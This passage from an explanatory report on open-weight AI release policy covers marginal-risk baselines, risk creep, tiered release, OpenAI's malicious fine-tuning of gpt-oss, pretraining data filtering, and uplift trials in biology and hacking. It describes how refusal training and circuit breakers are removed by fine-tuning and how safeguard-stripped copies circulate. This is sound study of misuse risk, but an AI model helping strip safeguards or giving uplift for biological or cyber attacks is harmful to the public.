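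That second finding dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. It is a poor guide to Kimi K3, which can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own. It also covers only the search for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often treat "cybersecurity" as one threat when writing malware, for instance, needs its own analysis. Identifying threats, the first step, therefore needs care, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

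### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven misuses and checked how well it covered the six steps. The table counts the studies by how fully they covered each step.

| Step | Clear | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing defences | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
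| Ease of defence | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Nearly all the studies described a threat clearly, but only one, on child sexual abuse material, properly compared the threat with what was possible before. It was also the only study to complete all six steps. It found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums it examined, which established the existing risk. It then showed that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models.

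The biological weapons study also identified its threat clearly, as untrained people obtaining and making pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But it did not compare the help a model gives with what is already on the internet, or consider that people can sometimes defeat the safeguards of closed models. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing propaganda through accounts that platforms do not detect. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing. If so, making propaganda cheaper to write adds less risk than the study suggests.

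Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk. A study that did not assess marginal risk is also not evidence that the risk is small. Because they chose only one study per misuse, their counts illustrate common gaps but do not measure how common those gaps are.

### How ease of defence points to an intervention

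The fifth step makes the framework useful to people who have no say in the release. If an analyst finds that someone could easily block the new risk, the case for withholding the model gets weaker, and the analyst has found an intervention point. In the imagery example, the step shifts attention from the developer to the sites that host tailored models and the platforms where the images circulate. For phishing, the filters in email services and operating systems can catch a message whether a person or a model wrote it.

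Supporters of open models strongly emphasise this step. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists social media platforms, cybersecurity providers, fertiliser vendors and synthetic biology services among those who can reduce harm outside the model. It argues that a fixation on safeguards inside the model has led to proposals in the US Congress that would deter open releases of frontier models.

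However, a defence can be easy in principle and still not exist. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers models that could help people make biological weapons. It says much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the risk, but predicts a high number of deaths if such models are published now, because that screening is not in place.

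Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to anticipate new defences, so it matters when those defences will be ready. Suppose a release would add $30 million a year in expected harm, and a screening system would prevent 80 percent of it. If the system is running on the day of release, the expected harm over the first two years is $12 million. If the system takes two years to build, the expected harm is $60 million. An analyst who counts a defence that nobody has yet paid for as already running would understate the harm by $48 million.

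Even a complete analysis does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it covers only risks someone has already thought of. The framework also does not specify what the analyst should compare the release with.

### Which baseline to use

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a marginal risk assessment. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems (for instance, one with only 2023 technology), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers don't consistently specify which they use.

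In the earlier example, the companies' expected losses rose from $10 million a year to $40 million once criminals had AI. Suppose a new open model would raise them to $42 million. The new model would add $2 million to the post-AI baseline, for a total increase of $32 million over the pre-AI baseline.

Both numbers are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The post-AI baseline is the right one for estimating the effect of a single release decision, because withholding the new model would save only $2 million. The $32 million matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on defence, because the companies face all of it regardless of which model caused it. Much of the dispute would go away if developers published both figures.

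Leading companies have tested for marginal risk in different ways. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared their safety frameworks as of October 2025. Microsoft's baseline included open-weight models that were already available. Amazon's was public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Meta's threshold applied only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, Meta's test would clear both of two equally dangerous models, because for each one, the scenario could still occur with the other.

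Williams and colleagues give a parallel from liability law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Some courts would hold all five owners liable.

One advantage of a pre-AI baseline is that records exist for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports to estimate what the risk would be without language models, and experts review each scenario. This gets harder every year because, as most attackers come to use AI in some way, the records of attacks without it get older. A comparison with 2023 also includes the effects of every other change in crime and defence since then.

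If the baseline is a closed model, the fair comparison is with that model as a criminal can use it, with account bans, filters and monitoring in place. An open model with the same benchmark scores can therefore add risk. How much it adds depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, which benchmark scores do not measure. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards sometimes fail.

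### When the baseline drifts

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases can add up over many releases. Suppose the rule is that no release may raise expected harm by more than 5 percent over the current level, which starts at $10 million a year. If fifteen successive releases each use the full allowance, expected harm rises to $20.8 million a year, more than double the starting level, even though every developer followed the rule.

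The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this gradual increase in risk to a frog that does not notice the water getting hotter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep".

Stating the limit as a percentage makes the drift worse, because the allowance grows with the risk. In the example, the first release is allowed to add $500,000 and the fifteenth almost $1 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring increases in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. An absolute allowance slows the drift, but enough small increases can still add up to a large one.

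Open weights also make the drift in the baseline irreversible, because published weights stay there permanently, while a closed model drops out if its developer withdraws it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds some value in comparing a new model with others on the market, but specifically calls it "bad risk management policy" to make an open release depend on a comparison with the previous one.

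Companies can also cause drift by reacting to one another. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the option to weaken their safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

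The reasoning is that criminals will use the rival's model anyway. Williams and colleagues reply that total misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third unlikely. Switching to an open model can be hard, for example, because running it takes computing power that a customer of a closed service doesn't need. If closed developers relax their safeguards when an open model appears, the open release is a partial cause of the resulting harm, which an analyst who studies only the open model will miss.

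*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects on moral grounds, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" is not much of an excuse for putting lives at risk and that accepting that excuse makes cooperation harder. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not change the estimate of how much harm withholding one model would prevent.

The most direct way to address drift is to set a tolerable level of total risk before measuring any increases, as the *International AI Safety Report* recommends. In the example, the fifteenth release fails under a $20 million limit even though it adds only $1 million. Measuring every release from the same historical baseline has a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum considers such standards consistent and clear, but says they could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors keep using weaker safeguards. In June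 2025 it described the choice between fixed and moving baselines as unresolved.

Developers also have to share a fixed limit. In the example, the first fourteen use up nearly all of it, and the limit then blocks the fifteenth, although it would raise the total by the same 5 percent as each of the others. Developers who expect this have a reason to publish early. Some outside body would have to divide up the allowance, or at least track the total.

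Tse and colleagues propose a less rigid answer: developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release. This is better than judging each release alone, but a developer sees little of how people use other developers' models. And if a review finds that the combined risk is already too high, nobody can recall the open models that raised it, so only defences outside the models can reduce it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* therefore advises developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

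### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues' framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI tries to say where the threshold for an open-weight release should be. It covers only general-purpose models whose capabilities approach or match the frontier in some dangerous area. It takes its "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines", which are early warnings, from an existing framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. It then uses four dimensions to adjust the margin of safety for open weights:

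- **Deployment environment** is where and under what oversight people run the model. For open weights this could be a hospital, a bank or a criminal's own computer.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. For misuse, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without additional safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by further training, which requires worst-case fine-tuning tests.
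- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because its DNA suppliers screen their orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years if defences improve. Including the fourth dimension makes the fifth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps a formal part of the release decision.

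The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights in full, provided the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 by giving vetted security partners access first. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and reassess.

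A developer can keep a closed model in the yellow zone permanently, using identity checks and filters, but an open model's time there is mostly temporary because those controls no longer apply once the weights are released. A staged release is worth the delay only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as testers finding a problem that the developer can fix, or defenders repairing their software before criminals have the model.

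The biggest weakness is that the four dimensions have no common scale. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and reject separate tests for each dimension, but they do not say how much resilience offsets how much capability. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model that can give expert help with virology. One might think that DNA screening in the largest markets makes the risk tolerable and put the model in the green zone, while the other might notice that some suppliers do not screen and put it in the red zone. The framework provides no way to tell which analyst is wrong, so a developer that wants to publish can choose the judgment that suits it.

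Resilience is especially hard to assess because it differs between countries. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people can download an open model in any country with internet access. Using the average resilience of these countries would ignore those least able to cope, while using the resilience of the weakest would rule out many releases that most countries could handle.

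Drift can also return when the level of testing depends on the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed that frontier, standard testing for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. As the frontier advances, a model with a fixed ability to help attackers moves from the middle group to the lowest one without becoming less dangerous. The red lines can prevent this because they are defined by outcomes rather than by comparison with other models, but only if developers still test older capabilities against them.

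### Should the threshold be lower for open weights?

Tse and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones. The same capability is more likely to lead to harm when anyone can alter the model and nobody can monitor its use.

Of 1,000 attempted misuses, the filter from the previous section stopped 800 when the developer hosted the model and 40 when the developer published the weights. That leaves 200 misuses in the first case and 960 in the second, 4.8 times as many. If society will tolerate the same total harm from either model, the average misuse of the open one can do only about a fifth as much damage, so the open model needs a lower threshold.

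The size of the adjustment depends on how good the closed model's controls are. If the hosted filter stopped only 100 of 1,000 misuses, publishing the weights could add at most 100 to the 900 that already get through, so the two thresholds should be nearly the same. Tse and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services its developer sells.

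Irreversibility is a stronger argument, because it holds even when a closed model's filters are poor. Suppose testers miss a capability that does $1 million of harm a month. If the developer of a closed model notices after two months, it can withdraw the model and limit the harm to $2 million. If criminals keep using an open model for two years, the harm is $24 million. This difference matters more when a developer is less confident in its tests.

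However, developers who follow the framework could count the same danger twice. They are supposed to measure the capability that someone could extract by altering the model, and also to lower the threshold for the capability of the model as released, partly because people can alter it. A developer that applies the lowered threshold to the altered model has adjusted for alteration twice. After a worst-case test, developers should lower the threshold only for risks the test did not cover, such as being unable to monitor the model's use or recall it.

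Other considerations favor release. Defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems, which may raise resilience. Tse and colleagues suggest that outside researchers' work on finding threats could let developers raise the thresholds over time. Misuse of the largest models is also concentrated among well-resourced groups, because these models require substantial hardware and expertise.

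So the claim is right as a default, especially for a capability that no open model yet has and whose misuse could be catastrophic. It is much weaker for a model that matches what people can already download. The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be, and no single reduction could suit both cases.

### Releasing in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that models can be released at several levels of openness, and that a developer should open a model only as far as it can demonstrate safety. Most models could remain fully open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value could go to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment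 where they can run it without holding the weights. If no level is safe, the developer should not release the model.

These tiers resemble the yellow zone, but the two proposals give the decision to different people. Tse and colleagues write mainly for developers, who would place their own models in zones. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Otherwise, they say, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly objects that a company's own release test can keep changing without external oversight. Özcan and colleagues do not supply the thresholds either.

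The tiers also differ in how well they would keep the weights from spreading. A researcher with an approved download has a complete copy, and a single leak can make it available to anyone, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay with the developer, but its users lose local use and much of the freedom to modify the model, which are the main reasons for wanting open weights. For a model that would be dangerous in public, a vetted download makes sense only if the recipients can protect the files about as well as the developer does.

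These frameworks disagree most over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further intervention once research shows that the marginal risk is significant. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and they warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. When six out of seven studies are incomplete, the first rule usually leads to publishing and the second to waiting.

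Neither rule suits every misuse. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable when the early harms are small and defenders can learn from them, as with most phishing. It is a bad policy for biological weapons, because the first clear evidence could be an epidemic. Demanding proof of safety keeps the model from hospitals, researchers and defenders while the developer tries to prove that nobody will find a harmful use for it, which is rarely possible.

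## Experiments on released weights: how durable built-in safeguards are

The decision to release a model's weights depends on what people could do with them after altering them, and the surest way for a developer to find out is to alter them first. Researchers have tested two kinds of built-in safeguard this way. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it with the knowledge to answer them. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never acquires that knowledge. Refusals have proved easy to remove. Filtering has lasted much longer, but the best evidence for it covers only biology and small models.

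### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers of open models have often reported how frequently their models refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

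OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They imitated this attacker using the company's most effective internal training methods. After they removed the model's refusals, it declined almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

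For biology, they compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

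| Biology test | Task | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
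| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The altered model beat the human experts' score on the long written answers but not on debugging protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that task. The released version refused to give the written answers, so it scored zero on them. Anyone who tested only that version would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from the weights.

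Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already do. They may also understate how capable gpt-oss could become, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

### Why extra training barely improved its hacking

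The hacking version was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a small system to find a hidden string of text. On harder puzzles written for professionals, it scored slightly higher than the original model, but within the margin of error. It scored below o3 on every test. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

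Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

The improvement was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals had no effect on these tests. Browsing helped in only 4 percent of cases. Most failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had trained the model extensively in these general skills before the experiment.

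The developer's own training therefore largely set the upper limit on an altered model's hacking ability. Developers have raised that limit considerably since then. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack without malicious fine-tuning. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The gpt-oss hacking scores are thus a poor guide to current open models, although the testing method is still useful.

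### How the results informed the release

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions OpenAI considered before publishing the weights. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

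OpenAI thus used both a fixed threshold and an estimate of marginal risk relative to models already available. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release, alongside considerations such as threat models and available safeguards. They think the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

Using both tests is better than relying on either alone. The marginal comparison alone would have allowed a long series of small increases, a problem Wallace and colleagues warn about. But the fixed threshold was not far away, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology a month earlier. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. They called for better ways to stop users from training models towards harm, and for more investment in society's resilience.

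### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can stay ignorant of dangerous biology after someone tries to teach it. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, one on the full collection of text and others on filtered versions. Because the models were otherwise so similar, the team could attribute differences between them to the filtering with some confidence.

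Their filter works in two stages. A simple search flags documents that contain at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". A small language model then estimates whether each flagged document is about dangerous biology. More than 90 percent of documents pass the first stage and need no further review. The strictest filter in the experiments skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data.

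Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, because some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on this set, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a harder version in which the model could not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

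The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. However, some of the test questions concern viral vectors, which researchers also use for gene therapy, so a model that cannot answer them is less useful to those researchers. The strictest filter also discarded many harmless documents because O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something dangerous.

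Running the second stage of filtering took only about 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the model. That share should fall for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. For a model with ten times as many parameters trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08 percent. A larger model might need a stricter filter, but even one that needed several times as much computation would add little to the total for training.

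### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Circuit breaking, one of the best of those later safeguards, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on Wikipedia text with no focus on biology quickly made it ineffective, so a company adapting an open model to its own business could accidentally remove the protection. The same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

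Each attempt to retrain a filtered model for ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. The attacker in the gpt-oss study could spend at least 7,000 times as much. Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this too burdensome for most attackers.

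Besides the money, the attacker needs to find the right scientific text and tell good material from bad. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their own biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice who needs a model because they don't understand virology would struggle to teach it the subject, and an expert who could teach it has less need of the model. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack the skill a model would give them, and biosecurity analysts worry most about these people having access.

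An attacker may not need to retrain the model if the missing information is available elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model with a search engine could presumably also answer well when the information is easy to find.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers little extra help in this situation, because a person with a search engine could find the same page. This is reasonable for simple facts but less convincing for a technical paper that the person couldn't understand alone, since a model might explain it or apply it to their problem.

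Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using information supplied to them. The combination also protected against several other attacks better than either method alone. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text. Both safeguards are in the same file, so an attacker can work on both in private for as long as they like. The two safeguards are therefore less independent of each other than a model safeguard and a DNA supplier's checks would be.

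O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately incorrect biology documents to the training data, expecting this to strengthen the effect of filtering. It gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to help them guess.

### Two conflicting results on filtering

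OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut in biology text. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed similarly on biology.

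The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a subject from half the documents about it. If 1,000 documents explain a fact and a model needs only 50 to learn it, the model will still learn the fact after 500 are removed, but might not after 990 are. The gpt-oss comparison was also less controlled, because o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in more than their training data. The comparison is good evidence against mild filtering, but it does not show that thorough filtering would fail.

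It remains uncertain whether thorough filtering works in the largest models. gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Kimi K3 about 400 times as many. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering also greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. But they do not know whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering, or whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that pass the filter. Casper and O'Brien led both the experiments and the review, so they are raising doubts about a method they tested themselves.

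Developers could help settle the matter by publishing how much data they filtered and how much computation they used. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit these figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a disappointing result reflects a limit of filtering in general or a weak filter.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of what a model contributes to biological misuse is specialised knowledge that most users never need. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data and still sell a model that writes software or summarises contracts. But hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, including reading code, finding errors, using tools and following a long plan. Removing enough text to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model for programmers.

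The gpt-oss results support this explanation. The model failed at hacking mainly because of general weaknesses, which developers will want to fix for other users. As a model gets better at long programming tasks, it is likely to get better at attacking networks too, even without training on hacking material.

Models can also get more feedback on hacking than on laboratory work. A model can run code, check whether it works and try again, so it can learn some hacking skills through practice. It cannot grow a virus in a training environment, so for laboratory skills it depends more on what people have written.

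Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as producing toxic language. They leave open whether it can limit capabilities, such as offensive hacking, that are closely tied to beneficial ones.

In an early result, removing cyber-related material from the training of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on Moonshot's own hacking test by only about a tenth. Removing the material may be worthwhile if the lost tenth includes the most dangerous tasks, but a criminal would still have a very capable tool.

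Some developers do not want to remove these skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had a legitimate reason to do so, because defenders can use such a model to find flaws in their software. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, but the added safeguards offer limited protection if users can later remove them.

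To filter out sexual imagery, developers commonly exclude websites with large amounts of adult content, but Casper and colleagues report that they follow no common standard. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* used only text, so for now they are weak evidence about image generators. The review lists how to extend filtering to images as an open question.

### GLM-5.2 and the tests developers leave out

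Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove, but they can still stop people who never try to remove them. Some developers barely include them. In 2026, SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both harmful and legitimate uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In both areas, its capabilities were only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

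The hacking result is not especially unusual. gpt-oss also refused none of OpenAI's hacking tests, and o3 refused only 0.7 percent of the time, because many such tasks resemble legitimate security work. The biology result is more worrying because the released gpt-oss would not answer the long questions about biological threats, which shows that a developer of open models can train for refusal there. An opportunist using GLM-5.2 may not need to find an altered copy to get answers.

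CAISI also measured how well GLM-5.2's safeguards resist users who try to get around them by how they word their requests. These scores are useful to a company that hosts the model, since its customers cannot change the weights. They are much less useful for predicting what happens on a private computer, where, as CAISI points out, users can circumvent the safeguards however robust they are. Transformer reports that Hugging Face carries thousands of copies with the safeguards already removed, so many users need not do this themselves.

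Tests of altered models, such as the gpt-oss study, are therefore the most informative for a release decision, but few developers seem to provide adequate evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices were largely built around closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes four approaches to evaluation that would take those risks into account. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none.

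The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, and many open models are probably too weak to justify an expensive worst-case test. Suppose such a test costs $2 million and detects a hidden dangerous capability three times out of four. If one model in 20 has a capability that would do $100 million of harm after release, testing a model prevents an expected $3.75 million of harm, assuming the developer withholds any model that fails. If only one model in 100 has it, the test prevents an expected $750,000 of harm, which is less than the test costs.

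The value of testing also depends on what attackers already have. If criminals could do 80 percent of the same harm with another open model, the first test would again save only $750,000. Expensive testing therefore makes most sense for models that are ahead of other open models in some dangerous area. These are also the models whose risk nobody can estimate from an earlier release.

Outside researchers can run the same experiment on downloaded weights. Their results may help defenders prepare but come too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

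### From a test score to actual harm

A worst-case test measures what a model can do under favourable conditions, which is only one factor in expected harm. Most of the gpt-oss evaluations used harmless tasks as proxies for important steps in an attack. Even TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories, required only written answers.

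In a hypothetical case, a model raises the share of would-be attackers who can plan the biology correctly from 20 percent to 80 percent. If 1 percent of those with a correct plan can carry out the laboratory work, the share of would-be attackers who succeed rises from 0.2 percent to 0.8 percent. If half of them can, it rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. The model's test scores would be the same in both cases, but trials with human participants can help distinguish them because they measure what people achieve with a model's help.

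A similar gap appears in hacking. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 on attacks that each require several stages. The model often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but finished none of the attacks. On a separate set of open-ended research problems, it made relevant progress but solved none of them. These failures suggest that its success on short tasks would overstate what a novice could accomplish with it, though a skilled criminal could still do harm by taking over where the model gets stuck.

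Experiments on released weights are better at showing which safeguards will fail than at predicting how many attacks will follow. The evidence is strong enough to justify thorough filtering for biology before release, because filtering takes little computing and the possible harm is very large. Developers can do less about hacking by altering the model, because the dangerous skills are also very useful for legitimate work, so owners of vulnerable networks should not rely on built-in safeguards.

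## Trials with people: whether a model supplies what attackers lack

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task when they have an AI model. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group a model and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more capable than people who don't.

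The result of such a trial helps a defender decide where to act. If participants fail for reasons the model does not fix, such as poor laboratory technique, withholding the model would prevent few attacks. Withholding it would prevent more if it supplies what participants lacked, at least until attackers find a substitute. After an open release, defenders have to rely on later obstacles to prevent those attacks, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

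In an early trial, published by RAND in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would often produce a gap that large). With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested dated from the summer of 2023.

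### Written and computer-based tasks

SecureBio and the data company Scale AI found a much larger effect with newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

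The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without models, so much of the estimate depends on a handful of individuals.

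Novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, for instance, novices with models scored 28 percent, experts 22 percent, and novices without models 5 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent alone, while novices using them scored 25 percent. Some of this gap therefore came from how people used the models, and it may shrink as people learn when to trust them.

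Models gave no advantage on one set of problems, where novices scored 53 percent with them and 58 percent without. Everyone given this set also received the scientific paper that explained the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit of a model, because participants no longer had to search for the information. However, they had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

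Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was larger and produced a less alarming result. Amazon asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an Amazon model that was not yet released, and others used a search engine. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

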